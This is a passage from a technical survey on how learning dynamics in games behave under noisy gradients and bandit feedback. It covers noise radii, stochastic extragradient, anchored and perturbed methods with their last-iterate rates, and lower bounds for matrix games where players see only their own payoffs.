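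In discrete time, let σ² be the total variance of the noise, let B bound the exact gradients, and scale the regularizer as in the first section. Lotidis and colleagues define a noise radius r₀ by

r₀² = η(σ² + B²)/μ.

For every r > r₀, play that starts outside the ball of radius r around the equilibrium enters the ball within D/(μη(r² − r₀²)) rounds on average, where D is the initial divergence from equilibrium. If the equilibrium is interior and the noise can push play in every direction, the distribution of x_t converges to a unique stationary distribution. Play then spends at least a fraction 1 − r₀²/r² of all rounds inside the ball, if the ball lies in the interior of the strategy set.

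The proof sums the one-step inequality from the first section, which bounds the long-run average of the squared distance by r₀². The squared distance is at least r² in every round spent outside the ball, so at most a fraction r₀²/r² of rounds can be outside.

These bounds are conservative. We can see this in the one-dimensional example with Gaussian noise and x restricted to [−1, 1], a restriction that hardly affects play. With η = 0.1, r₀² is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees that play is within 0.5 of equilibrium in at least 20% of rounds, but the actual share is about 97%. Starting from x = 1, the bound on the expected time to get that close is 100 rounds, while play without noise takes seven.

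Play concentrates near equilibrium but still makes large excursions. Without the restriction to [−1, 1], the player is more than 1 from equilibrium in about one of every 76,000 rounds. Over an endless run, play exceeds any given distance from equilibrium infinitely often and comes back each time. It also returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, as the noiseless orbits of matching pennies do, but the waits between returns can be very long.

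### Noise in the game xy

The game xy has no inward pull to balance the noise. Let a_t be the expected squared distance from equilibrium. The gradient step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², and the noise adds η²σ², because its product with the rest of the step averages to zero:

a_{t+1} = (1 + η²)a_t + η²σ².

Adding σ² to both sides turns this into a_{t+1} + σ² = (1 + η²)(a_t + σ²), so after T rounds

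a = (1 + η²)^T(a_0 + σ²) − σ²,

where a_0 is the starting value. With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, players who start exactly at equilibrium have a mean squared distance of about 1.7 after 100 rounds and about 21,000 after 1,000. Without noise they would never have moved.

As in the game without noise, averaging helps only if the step size shrinks as the horizon T grows. For η = 1/√T, play typically stays at a distance of order 1 from equilibrium, and the error of averaged play is of order 1/√T.

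In continuous time the rotation adds nothing to the distance from equilibrium, so only the noise causes the outward drift. Lotidis and colleagues show that the expected squared distance grows by 2s² per unit of time and that no stationary distribution exists. With probability one, play eventually gets closer to equilibrium than where it started, because its distance from equilibrium behaves like that of a two-dimensional Brownian motion, but the expected time for this to happen is infinite.

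They extend the continuous-time result to other games, including matching pennies, that have an interior equilibrium and satisfy the monotonicity condition with equality everywhere. In discrete time they prove only that the expected divergence goes to infinity, and the proof requires a condition on the regularizer that unconstrained gradient steps meet and Hedge does not. They ran 100,000 simulations of Hedge in matching pennies, each lasting 100 rounds, and the final strategies clustered near the corners, where both players use almost pure strategies. For games between these two types, they expect play to wander in the directions where the field only rotates and to drift toward equilibrium in the others, but they have not proved this.

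### Noise drives play toward pure strategies

Noise alone can push play toward the corners. If a Hedge player has two actions whose expected payoffs are always equal, the log-odds between them follow a random walk without drift, and log-odds far from zero in either direction correspond to nearly pure strategies. With η = 0.1 and a noise variance of 1 in the observed payoff difference, a player who starts from equal probabilities takes a little over 2,000 rounds on average to bring one action's probability below 1%. After 10,000 rounds, the chance that one of the actions is below 1% is about 65%.

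In matching pennies, the payoffs move play around the equilibrium and do not counter this effect. The divergence E from the second section is a convex function of the players' log-odds, so random changes raise it on average. If the log-odds receive noise of variance s² per unit of time, E rises at the average rate

½s²(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)),

which is positive everywhere except at the corners.

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, prove that noise drives play close to pure strategies in every finite game. Their model is continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader with entropy or similar regularizers, and noise that affects the payoffs in every direction at every profile. For any noise level and every small ε, each player reaches, in finite expected time, a strategy that puts probability at least 1 − ε on a single action.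 Play returns near pure strategies infinitely often, but the pure strategy may change from one visit to the next.

The theorem's bound on the waiting time is too large to predict it well. For Hedge, the bound grows exponentially in 1/ε², while the actual waiting time in the random-walk example grows only like the square of log(1/ε).

Play can converge with positive probability only to a pure Nash equilibrium. Only strict equilibria, in which any player would lose by switching actions, are stable. Stability here means that play starting close enough stays close and converges with probability as near to one as desired. At a strict equilibrium, the current action's advantage in total payoff grows in proportion to time t, while the accumulated noise grows only slightly faster than √t. At a mixed equilibrium, the actions in use have equal expected payoffs, so nothing offsets the noise.

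Cauvin and colleagues extend the criterion from single profiles to faces of the strategy space, which are sets of profiles that use only certain actions. A face is stable exactly when no player has a reply outside it that does at least as well as their current strategy. Matching pennies has no stable face apart from the whole space, since from every corner one player gains by switching. Play leaves any region away from the boundary in finite expected time, and its expected return time is infinite. But play does not stay near any corner or edge permanently, so the players keep switching between nearly pure strategies. The theorem does not show that play converges to the boundary with probability one.

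The result also depends on how the noise enters. In models where random shocks affect the growth of populations that each play a fixed strategy, suitable noise can make any pure strategy stable, whether or not it is an equilibrium. If the only noise comes from opponents drawing their actions at random, that noise vanishes when they play pure strategies, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Rules that respond to realized actions

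Players who see only each other's drawn actions cannot fix the problem just by shrinking their steps at the usual no-regret rate. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, prove this for two-player games with two actions each whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. The game need not be zero-sum. Both players' rules must meet three conditions:

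- Regret is at most of order √t against every sequence of opponent actions.
- The mixed strategy in round t depends only on t and on how often the opponent has used each action so far.
- In each round, the probability of a given action either never falls or never rises as the frequency of the opponent's first action increases. The direction may change between rounds.

Under these conditions, the players' mixed strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one.

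The proof starts from a weakness of low-regret rules, which must respond strongly to tiny changes in how often the opponent plays each action. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent mixes equally for most of t rounds and then shows heads for the last α√t. Always playing the action that beats heads would earn about α√t in those final rounds. If the player's regret is at most c√t and α exceeds c, the player must move away from equal probabilities before the end, even though the final rounds change the opponent's overall frequency of heads by only about 1/√t.

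An opponent who always mixes equally produces changes of the same size by chance. If the player uses Hedge on total payoffs with step size 1/√t, the log-odds in a late round are approximately normal with standard deviation 2, so the probability of heads lies outside the range from 25% to 75% about 58% of the time. With exact payoffs, the same player would stay at one half. Muthukumar and colleagues prove by contradiction that the strategies of two learning players cannot both converge, because if they did, the opponent's draws would still be random enough to cause these swings.

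The theorem also covers rules that give extra weight to a fixed number of recent actions, including Optimistic Hedge, even though Optimistic Hedge converges with exact payoffs. An extension covers adaptive step sizes that keep play at least as far from equilibrium as some rule meeting the three conditions. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that the third condition is unnecessary, and prove this when the opponent is already at equilibrium.

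The theorem doesn't cover rules with higher regret. With step sizes of t^(−0.7), Hedge has regret of order t^0.7, and against an opponent at equilibrium its log-odds fluctuate by only about 2t^(−0.2), which goes to zero. When both players used these step sizes in simulations of 100 million rounds, their strategies still oscillated, but much less. Whether such rules converge is an open question. Muthukumar and colleagues also point to smoothly calibrated strategies, which respond to forecasts of the opponent's play. These can converge, but they lack the no-regret guarantee and are intractable in large games.

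Rules that depend on the order of past actions can also fail to satisfy the second condition. Projected gradient descent is an example, because it discards part of a step at the boundary. Failing the condition does not by itself make it converge. With step sizes 1/√t against an opponent at equilibrium, the variances of the random steps sum to infinity, so play keeps moving. Adaptively perturbed mirror descent does not satisfy the condition either, because it pulls play toward a reference strategy that it updates during the run. Nor does Cai and colleagues' payoff-only version of playing the average, in which players hold each profile for many rounds and learn from their own payoffs.

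## Monotone games with noisy gradients

In the game xy, noisy gradient steps push play away from equilibrium. Extragradient and optimistic steps stop the outward spiral when gradients are exact, but with noisy gradients, play keeps moving around at a distance from equilibrium that depends on the noise. To make play converge, the players must add an inward pull that the game lacks, which introduces another error. The best guarantee for the strategies played in every round t is of order t^(−1/4), while the average over T rounds achieves T^(−1/2).

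The gradient field F is monotone and L-Lipschitz throughout, and σ² bounds the total variance of the noise. Strategy sets have finite diameter D, except in the game xy and in results described as unconstrained.

### The rate of the average

In 2011 Juditsky, Nemirovski and Tauvel analyzed mirror-prox, the mirror descent version of extragradient, with noisy gradients. The average of its trial points has an expected weak gap of order

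LD²/T + σD/√T.

The first term is the error that remains with exact gradients. With L = D = 1, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the two terms are 0.0001 and 0.001.

The second term comes from the maximum in the definition of the weak gap. Let ξ_t be the noise at the trial point w_t. With noise, the sum that bounds the gap changes by Σ⟨ξ_t, w_t − p⟩. For a fixed profile p, this change is zero on average because the players choose w_t before they see the noise. But the weak gap uses the worst p for the run, which can depend on the noise. Choosing p afterwards adds at most D‖Σξ_t‖, and ‖Σξ_t‖ is about σ√T. Dividing by T gives σD/√T.

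No method can improve on this order. Suppose a single player has loss δx or −δx on an interval of length D and observes the slope with noise of standard deviation σ. If δ is about σ/√T, the player cannot reliably tell the two losses apart after T rounds, and ending up at the wrong end of the interval gives a loss δD above the minimum, which is about σD/√T.

In matrix games the weak gap equals the duality gap, so the 1/√T rate also holds for the duality gap of averaged play. In a nonlinear game, a weak gap of that order only guarantees a strong gap of order T^(−1/4).

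In *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, Yoon and Loizou (2026) study unbounded strategy sets and let the noise grow with the distance from equilibrium. They show that with steps 1/√t, both the last iterate and the average of extragradient can diverge to infinity. With steps t^(−α), for α between ½ and 1, the weak gap of the average over a bounded region decreases at the rate T^(−(1−α)), though only on an event of high probability.

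### Extragradient in the noisy game xy

Extragradient contracts too weakly to overcome the noise. Let a_t be the expected squared distance from equilibrium, and let the trial step and the real step have independent noise and the same length η. In the game xy,

a_{t+1} = (1 − η² + η⁴)a_t + η²(1 + η²)σ².

For small η, the inward pull removes a fraction η² of the squared distance each round, and the noise adds η²σ². The factors of η² cancel, so a_t levels off near σ² however small η is. With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the limit is 1.02.

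Shrinking the step size doesn't help either. To leading order, a_{t+1} is a weighted average of a_t and σ², with weight η_t² on σ². So a_t tends to σ² if the squared step sizes have an infinite sum, and otherwise converges to a value between its starting value and σ². With optimistic steps, a_t follows the same recursion to leading order. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) demonstrated this kind of failure in bilinear games. Zheng, Li and So also ran both methods on a noisy bilinear problem in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026), and neither converged.

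The average of the iterates from the same run is accurate because the noise cancels out, as in Polyak–Ruppert averaging. In a run with η = 0.1 and σ = 1 that starts at distance 1 from equilibrium, the average after 10,000 rounds is typically about 0.01 away, and the last iterate is about 1 away.

### Longer trial steps, shorter real steps

The remedy in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) is to give the two steps different lengths. With a trial step of length γ and a real step of length η, the recursion becomes

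a_{t+1} = ((1 − ηγ)² + η²)a_t + η²(1 + γ²)σ².

The inward pull is now about 2ηγ and the noise is still of order η², so shortening only the real step η reduces the noise more than the pull. Steps of γ = 0.5 and η = 0.01 shrink the squared distance by about 1% per round, almost the same rate as two equal steps of 0.1, but a_t levels off at about 0.013σ² instead of the 1.02σ² reached with equal steps.

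In general unconstrained monotone games, the base point x_t converges with probability one if γ_tη_t has an infinite sum while η_t² and γ_t²η_t have finite sums. When F is linear, the residual can fall as fast as 1/√t.

In a game, the trial points matter as well as the base point because players have to play them. With optimistic steps, players play only the trial points. A trial step of length γ adds noise of size γσ. In the example with γ = 0.5, the trial points stay about 0.52σ from equilibrium on average, even though the base point is much closer.

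For the trial points, which are the strategies actually played, to converge as well, γ_t has to shrink. In the game xy, their squared distance from equilibrium is about γ_t²σ² from the trial noise plus η_tσ²/(2γ_t) from the base point. The pull γ_tη_t cannot shrink faster than 1/t, or the effect of the starting point never dies out. The best choice is γ_t of order t^(−1/4) and η_t of order t^(−3/4), which gives trial points at a distance of order t^(−1/4) from equilibrium.

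When the noise comes from sampling a dataset, using the same sample for both steps can undo the benefit of separating them. Yoon and Loizou construct a problem in which extragradient with separated steps then diverges with probability one. A variant of the game xy shows why. Let the observed gradient at z be F(z) + 2z or F(z) − 2z with equal probability, so it is correct on average. The extragradient update includes a term equal to ηγ times the result of applying the gradient field twice. Applying the rotation F twice gives −z, which points inward, but applying the same noisy sample twice gives (4 − 1)z = 3z on average, which points outward. With independent samples, the average is −z again. In other problems, using the same sample works better.

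### Noise that vanishes at equilibrium

Some noise disappears as play approaches equilibrium. A measurement error may be proportional to the size of the gradient, or every example in a dataset may have a zero gradient at the solution. Suppose the expected squared length of the observed gradient is at most ρ‖F(x)‖², where ρ = 1 means no noise. At the limit of this bound, for small steps in the game xy, each round changes the expected squared distance by a fraction of about

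ρη² − 2ηγ.

With equal steps, the expected squared distance falls only if ρ is below 2. For larger ρ, the real step η must be shorter than 2γ/ρ, but it need not shrink over time. With ρ = 4 and η = γ/4, the expected squared distance falls by a fraction γ²/4 per round, so the last iterate converges geometrically.

Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for optimistic steps in *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback*. If the noise is proportional to the gradient, each player's regret stays bounded by a constant for all T. If the noise does not vanish, the regret guarantees have the same order as against an adversary.

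*Optimal Rates for Federated Variational Inequalities Under Different Relaxations of Bounded Variance* (Novoselov, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) considers noise with a proportional part and a constant part. For a single machine, its results give a weak gap of order ρLD²/T + σD/√T, with a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. When the constant part is absent, the rate for averages also improves, from 1/√T to 1/T. The constant part cannot be absent in matching pennies with sampled actions, because the opponent's draws are most random at the equilibrium.

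### The cost of a perturbation

A perturbation gives every monotone game an inward pull. Add ½τ‖x_i − r_i‖² to each player's loss, where r is a fixed reference profile and τ is the strength. As with anchoring, the gradient field becomes F(x) + τ(x − r), which is τ-strongly monotone, so noisy steps can approach the perturbed game's unique equilibrium x_τ. The equilibrium condition at x_τ rearranges to

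⟨F(x_τ), x_τ − y⟩ ≤ τ⟨x_τ − r, y − x_τ⟩ ≤ τD² for every profile y.

So x_τ has a strong gap of at most τD² in the original game. After T rounds with suitable steps, the noise leaves play at a distance of order σ/(τ√T) from x_τ. Plain gradient steps of length 1/(τt) satisfy the earlier bound for strongly monotone games, with μ replaced by τ and the gradient bound G in place of σ. If the exact gradients are at most U in size, moving a distance d changes the strong gap by at most (LD + U)d. The strong gap of the last iterate is therefore at most of order

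τD² + (LD + U)σ/(τ√T).

A stronger perturbation increases the bias but reduces the error from noise. Choosing τ of order T^(−1/4) balances the two terms and gives a gap of order T^(−1/4). If every constant is 1 and T = 10,000, each term is 0.1, so the total is 0.2. Reducing the total to 0.02 takes 100 million rounds.

The trade-off occurs even in the game xy, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. With the reference at distance 1 from equilibrium, x_τ is at distance τ/√(1 + τ²). With a fixed step η that is small compared with τ, noise leaves play at a squared distance of about ησ²/(2τ) from x_τ. For play to get near x_τ within T rounds, η must be at least of order 1/(τT). Gradient steps with fixed η, τ and reference therefore cannot get closer to equilibrium than order T^(−1/4) in this game.

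Abe and colleagues' adaptively perturbed mirror descent instead reduces the bias by updating the reference during the run. With noisy gradients, this gave a last-iterate gap of order T^(−1/10) in 2024, up to logarithmic factors. A 2025 version with a periodically restarted anchor improved the rate to T^(−1/7). Chen and Mazumdar reached T^(−1/6) in 2024 with a generalized Frank–Wolfe method, but they also needed the second derivatives of the payoff to be Lipschitz.

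Zheng and colleagues obtained a T^(−1/4) rate by applying the simple perturbation above to extragradient and optimistic steps. Their step sizes are 2/(τ(t + b)), where the offset b is of order 1/τ² and prevents very long early steps. The players have to know T to choose τ. If they continue past round T without lowering τ, the extra rounds reduce the noise but not the bias.

### Chasing a moving equilibrium

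Players who don't know the horizon can gradually lower the perturbation strength τ_t, but this moves the perturbed equilibrium they are approaching. Zheng and colleagues show that changing the strength from τ to τ′ moves this equilibrium by at most (τ − τ′)/τ times the distance between the reference and an equilibrium of the original game. If τ_t is of order t^(−δ), the perturbed equilibrium therefore moves by at most order 1/t per round.

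With steps of order t^(−b), play makes up a fraction of order t^(−b−δ) of its distance to the target each round. Three errors remain:

| Error | Order |
|---|---|
| Bias of the perturbed equilibrium | t^(−δ) |
| Distance due to noise, about σ√(η_t/τ_t) | t^(−(b−δ)/2) |
| Lag behind the moving equilibrium | t^(−(1−b−δ)) |

Setting the exponents equal gives δ = 1/5 and b = 3/5, so every error is of order t^(−1/5). Zheng and colleagues prove this rate for both of their methods. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Regularized Gradient Methods for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Ito and colleagues, 2026) independently proves it for rules that update once per round. Both groups could prove the faster rate T^(−1/4) only for a known horizon, which suggested that a slower rate might be unavoidable when players don't know the horizon.

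If the lag did not matter, the other two errors would allow δ = 1/4 and b = 3/4. The pull would then close a fraction of order 1/t of the distance each round, while the target moves by order 1/t. The lag bound would no longer shrink, so a proof with this schedule has to measure progress another way.

### Comparing play with a noise-free run

Sohrabi and colleagues found such a proof for unconstrained games. They compare the noisy run with an imaginary run that has the same starting point and schedule but exact gradients. ChatGPT found a sign error in an earlier version of their proof and suggested this comparison to fix it. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, extended the argument to the constrained case, settling whether an anytime rate of t^(−1/4) is possible there.

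Their rule is projected gradient descent with an anchor. Starting from x_0, the players update

x_{t+1} = the projection of x_t + β_t(x_0 − x_t) − η_t g_t onto X,

where g_t is the one noisy gradient they see at the profile they played. With bounded noise variance, one can take β_t = 2/(t + 2) and η_t = 1/(L(t + 2)^(3/4)). The ratio β_t/η_t is the strength of the equivalent perturbation, and it is of order t^(−1/4).

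Let u_t be the noise-free run, which Kim and Alacaoglu call the shadow sequence. The distance between its consecutive profiles shrinks at rate 1/t. The argument used for anchored gradient steps with exact gradients then bounds the residual at u_t by terms of order 1/(tη_t) and β_t/η_t, both of order t^(−1/4). This argument does not require u_t to be close to the moving equilibrium, so the lag no longer matters.

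The next step bounds the distance between play and its shadow. Both runs have the same anchor, so its position cancels when we subtract one update from the other. Projection cannot increase the distance between two points. By monotonicity, the exact part of the two gradient steps multiplies the squared distance by at most (1 − β_t)² + η_t²L². The noise has mean zero given the past, so it contributes only its variance:

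expected ‖x_{t+1} − u_{t+1}‖² ≤ (1 − 2/(t + 2)) × (expected ‖x_t − u_t‖²) + σ²/(L²(t + 2)^(3/2)).

At step t, new noise adds order t^(−3/2) to the expected squared distance between play and its shadow, while the anchor removes a fraction of order 1/t of what earlier noise contributed. The expected squared distance is therefore of order t^(−1/2), and play is typically within order t^(−1/4) of its shadow.

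It remains to carry the shadow's small residual over to actual play. The tangent residual is unsuitable because it can jump. Let a single player have loss x on the interval [0, 1]. At the equilibrium 0 the boundary blocks the whole gradient and the tangent residual is 0, but at every x above 0 it is 1. Kim and Alacaoglu instead use the natural residual,

L‖x − the projection of x − F(x)/L onto X‖,

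which measures how far an exact gradient step of length 1/L would move play. In the example, with L = 1, it equals x. In general, two profiles at distance d have natural residuals that differ by at most √2·Ld. The shadow's tangent residual bounds its natural residual, so the natural residual of play is also of order t^(−1/4). On a bounded set, this gives a strong gap of the same order.

The variance may even grow with the squared distance from x_0, which matters when strategies are unbounded. The constants are moderate for this literature. If LD = σ = 1, the proof bounds the root-mean-square residual below 1 after about 27,000 rounds and below 0.1 after about 270 million.

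### Rates and experiments

The table lists last-iterate rates, without logarithmic factors, for rules that use a fixed number of fresh gradients per round. The noise has bounded variance unless otherwise noted in the last column.

| Source | Rate | Horizon | Setting and further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe and colleagues, 2024 | T^(−1/10), gap | Known | Bounded sets |
| Abe and colleagues, 2025 | T^(−1/7), gap | Known | Bounded sets |
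| Chen and Mazumdar, 2024 | T^(−1/6), gap | Known | Bounded sets, Lipschitz second derivatives |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | T^(−1/4), gap | Known | Two-player convex-concave games |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | T^(−1/4), gap | Known | Bounded sets |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | t^(−1/5), gap | Anytime | Two-player convex-concave games |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | t^(−1/5), gap | Anytime | Bounded sets |
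| Sohrabi and colleagues, 2026 | t^(−1/4), residual | Anytime | Unconstrained; variance may grow with ‖F(x)‖² |
| Kim and Alacaoglu, 2026 | t^(−1/4), residual and gap | Anytime | Constraints allowed; variance may grow with distance from the start |

In nonlinear games, the last iterate has a strong gap of order t^(−1/4), the same order as the bound on the average's strong gap implied by its weak gap. In matrix games, the average still has the better rate, with a duality gap of order T^(−1/2).

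Sohrabi and colleagues tested their anchored rule on the game xy, starting from (1, 1), with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate. After 1,000 gradient evaluations, its residual was nearly ten times smaller than any competing method's. Extragradient with separated steps had hardly improved on its starting point, although there is a theorem proving that it converges.

Abe and colleagues tested perturbed updates on games with random payoffs and additive noise, and reported that the perturbation sped up convergence considerably. Kim and Alacaoglu also used random payoff games, with 50 actions per player, but produced the noise by sampling rows and columns of the payoff matrix. They tuned each method on three validation runs and averaged the results of ten more. Their anchored rule did about as well as, or slightly better than, the two rules of Ito and colleagues and the anytime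 optimistic rule of Zheng and colleagues.

The small difference is only weak evidence about the exponents. Multiplying the number of rounds by ten improves a t^(−1/4) bound relative to a t^(−1/5) bound by only 12%, which differences in constants can easily hide.

### Faster rates from batches

Accumulative regularization, the method of Ji and colleagues, solves a sequence of regularized problems, starting each from the solution of the previous one. The regularization strength r_s in stage s grows almost fourfold per stage, while the reference shifts toward the most recent solutions. The method requires about σ²/ε² gradient samples for an expected residual of ε, up to logarithmic factors, whereas a single perturbation with a fixed reference requires order 1/ε⁴.

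The growing strength adds little bias because the reference gets closer to the solution. In stage s, the method has to come within about D/4^s of the perturbed solution, and the strength is roughly 4^sε/D. The bias from each stage is therefore of order ε, or somewhat less after the logarithmic corrections that make the sum converge.

In a strongly monotone game with strength r, getting within distance d of the solution takes about σ²/(r²d²) samples. Stage s has r = 4^sε/D and d = D/4^s, so each stage takes about σ²/ε² samples, and the number of stages grows only like log(1/ε). With a single perturbation of strength ε/D, play would have to come within ε/L of the perturbed solution, which takes about σ²L²D²/ε⁴ samples.

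The constants in the theorem are very large. For LD = σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first stage alone takes about 1.5 trillion samples, using the constant that Ji and colleagues give for their preferred subroutine. Kim and Alacaoglu's bound guarantees the same accuracy after 270 million samples, although the theorem's faster rate means that it needs fewer samples when ε is small enough.

Accumulative regularization averages a batch of gradients at one profile before each step. Players who agreed on a schedule and a horizon could imitate it by repeating each profile for as many rounds as the batch requires, and they would end the run with a residual of order 1/√T, up to logarithms. But they would spend a substantial part of the run in the early stages, where the theorem guarantees only that play is within a fixed fraction of D of the perturbed solution. Restarting with a smaller target each time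 would repeat such stages. The result therefore leaves open how fast play can converge if the bound must hold in every round.

### Faster rates from paired samples

Kim and Alacaoglu also have a method whose last iterate reaches a residual of order t^(−1/2) in every round, without batches or stages. It needs two gradients per round, taken at the current and the previous profile under the same random draw. Let g(x; ξ) be the noisy gradient at x when the draw is ξ. The method replaces the single noisy gradient with the estimate

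v_t = g(x_t; ξ_t) + (1 − 1/(t + 1))(v_{t−1} − g(x_{t−1}; ξ_t)).

If the noise is a random shift that is the same at every profile, the error of v_t is the average of all the shifts so far. This error has standard deviation σ/√t, yet v_t estimates the gradient at the current profile rather than at an average of old ones. More generally, the proof requires that, under the same draw, the noisy gradients at two profiles differ in mean square by an amount proportional to the distance between the profiles. Since play moves by only order 1/t per round, correcting the old estimate adds little new noise.

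With this estimate, the players can use steps of order t^(−1/2), as in anchored gradient steps with exact gradients, and get the same t^(−1/2) rate. In the experiments, the method outperformed all the single-gradient rules on the matrix games and on a constrained least-squares problem with 21,263 rows of data.

A program that samples rows of a matrix can easily evaluate the same row at two profiles, but players in a repeated game usually cannot evaluate the same random sample twice. For example, a firm that observes its marginal profit on Tuesday would also need to know what it would have been under Tuesday's demand if every firm had produced Monday's quantities. The firms could not find this out by producing Monday's quantities again on Wednesday, because demand would have changed again.

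### Regret and known lower bounds

The anchored rule's anytime convergence comes with a weaker regret bound. Kim and Alacaoglu bound the regret by order T^(3/4), compared with √T for mirror descent. The perturbation can add up to order t^(−1/4) to a player's regret in round t, which sums to order T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound on regret per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The anytime rule of Ito and colleagues had a regret bound of order T^(4/5).

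Averaging the anchored run doesn't restore the better rate. In the game xy with L = σ = 1 and a start at distance 1, the last iterate after 10,000 rounds is about 0.20 from equilibrium, almost entirely because of the anchor. The average cancels most of the noise but is about 0.25 away, because it includes earlier rounds in which the anchor was stronger. Without an anchor, the average of extragradient is about 0.01 away.

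The lower bounds do not rule out a faster last iterate. No method can beat order σD/√T for the weak gap, whether it returns an average or the last profile. For the residual, Ji and colleagues cite a convex-minimization lower bound of order (σ²/ε²) log(LD/ε) samples, which applies to games because convex minimization is the single-player case. Both bounds allow a rate close to t^(−1/2), while the best anytime guarantee with one noisy gradient per round is t^(−1/4). No proof is known that the last iterate must be slower than the average with noisy gradients, although there is one for payoff-only feedback.

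## Matrix games in which players see only their own payoffs

In a repeated matrix game, players may learn only how much they won or lost in each round. They see neither the opponent's action nor the payoffs their other actions would have given. Averaged play can still reach a duality gap of order T^(−1/2), as it does with noisy gradients. But Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Harder Path* that the last iterate's root-mean-square gap cannot fall faster than T^(−1/4) under this feedback. Ignoring constants, these rates give gaps of 0.01 for the average and 0.1 for the last iterate after 10,000 rounds.

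### How averaged play reaches T^(−1/2)

The standard algorithm for this feedback is EXP3, which runs Hedge on estimated losses. A player who draws action a with probability x(a) and incurs loss ℓ records an estimate of ℓ/x(a) for that action and zero for the others. If an action has loss 0.6 and probability 0.1, its estimate is 6 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.6. The estimates for rarely used actions are very noisy. The variant EXP3-IX adds a small number to x(a) in the denominator, which makes the estimates slightly too low but prevents huge values.

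If the players have A and B actions and both use EXP3-IX, their combined regret is at most 8√((A + B)T)·log(4(A + B)/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing this bound by T bounds the gap of averaged play. Each round's strategies can still keep oscillating around the equilibrium, and in some games the players need those oscillations to learn.

### Why an opponent at equilibrium teaches nothing

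Fiegel and colleagues use a family of games with two actions per player. Each entry of the game's matrix is the probability that the first player loses 1 to the second rather than 0.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ⅔ − ε | ⅓ + ε |
| Bottom | ⅓ | ⅔ |

The players don't know ε, which lies between −1/12 and 1/12. The second player's only equilibrium strategy is to mix equally, whatever ε is. The first player's equilibrium probability of top is 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.515 for ε = 0.01 and 0.485 for ε = −0.01. A first player who cannot tell these two games apart has to guess whether to play top more or less than half the time, and a wrong guess leaves a gap of at least |ε|/2.

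Suppose the second player plays left with probability ½ + δ. The first player's expected losses are then

½ + δ/3 − 2δε for top and ½ − δ/3 for bottom.

At δ = 0 both equal ½ for every ε, so the first player learns nothing about ε, however long it plays. For other values of δ, only the losses from top depend on ε, and they change by just 2δε. To estimate ε = 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01, the first player has to play top about 2,200 times if the opponent always plays left. If the opponent plays left 55% of the time, the first player has to play top about 250,000 times, even if it knows that percentage exactly.

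The second player's convergence therefore slows the first player's learning. Each round provides information of order (δε)² about ε, and the first player can reliably determine the sign of ε only once the total reaches a constant. If δ shrinks like t^(−a), the total after T rounds is of order ε²T^(1 − 2a), so the smallest detectable ε is of order T^(−(½ − a)). Choosing a = ½ would bring the second player to equilibrium quickly but leave the first player with a constant error. The two errors are of the same order, T^(−1/4), when a = ¼.

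To turn this into a proof, Fiegel and colleagues start with the game in which ε = 0. The gap in this game is at least |δ|/3, so a rule that guarantees a small gap must keep δ small. They then compare what the players observe in this game with what they would observe if ε were slightly positive or negative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of observations grows by at most 24δ²ε² per round. If the total stays small, the players must behave almost the same way in all three games. With ε of order T^(−1/4), the first player is then on the wrong side in one of the two games with nonzero ε with probability at least ¼.

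No rule can keep the root-mean-square gap below t^(−1/4)/236 in all these games, even if it only has to do so from some late round on. The constant 1/236 is so small that the bound is only about 0.0004 after 10,000 rounds. The theorem therefore limits how fast the gap can shrink but gives little information about its size in a typical run.

The theorem assumes that neither player's strategy depends on which columns the second player drew. Fiegel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the second player already knows their equilibrium strategy and has nothing to learn. But the assumption matters. When the first player mixes equally, right gives the second player ε more than left, so a second player who keeps track of their own actions can detect ε within about 1/ε² rounds and could pass it on through a prearranged code. If the second player shifts their mix by δ, the first player's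 two expected losses differ by about 2δ/3, which the first player can notice after about 1/δ² rounds. Shifts of order 1/√T could therefore carry a message while increasing the gap only slightly.

Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics does not rule out such codes, and that "uncoupled" play is hard to define exactly. Read literally, the theorem also does not cover ordinary rules like EXP3, in which the second player responds to the payoffs of their own actions.

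### Rare large shifts and steady small ones

The exponent depends on how one averages the gap over repeated runs. For p between 0 and 2, Fiegel and colleagues prove that the p-th root of the expected p-th power of the gap cannot fall faster than T^(−1/(2 + p)). This gives T^(−1/3) for the expected gap (p = 1) and T^(−1/4) for the root-mean-square gap (p = 2).

The reason is that the second player can reveal information about ε in two ways. They can shift their mix by a small δ in every round, which yields information of order δ²ε² and adds about δ^p to the p-th moment. Or they can stay at equilibrium except with a small probability q, when they play left for certain, which yields information of order qε² and adds about q to the p-th moment. The two yield about the same information when q is about δ². Rare large shifts then add about δ² to the p-th moment, which is less than δ^p when p is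 below 2.

With rare shifts, the first player needs Tqε² to be of order 1, and the second player's contribution to the p-th moment matches the first player's when q is about ε^p. Tε^(2 + p) must therefore be of order 1, which gives the stated exponent. For p above 2, steady shifts add less to the p-th moment than rare ones, and their size doesn't depend on p, so the lower bound stays at T^(−1/4). Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that it cannot be improved for any finite p.

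### Exploring in a few rounds and playing the average in the rest

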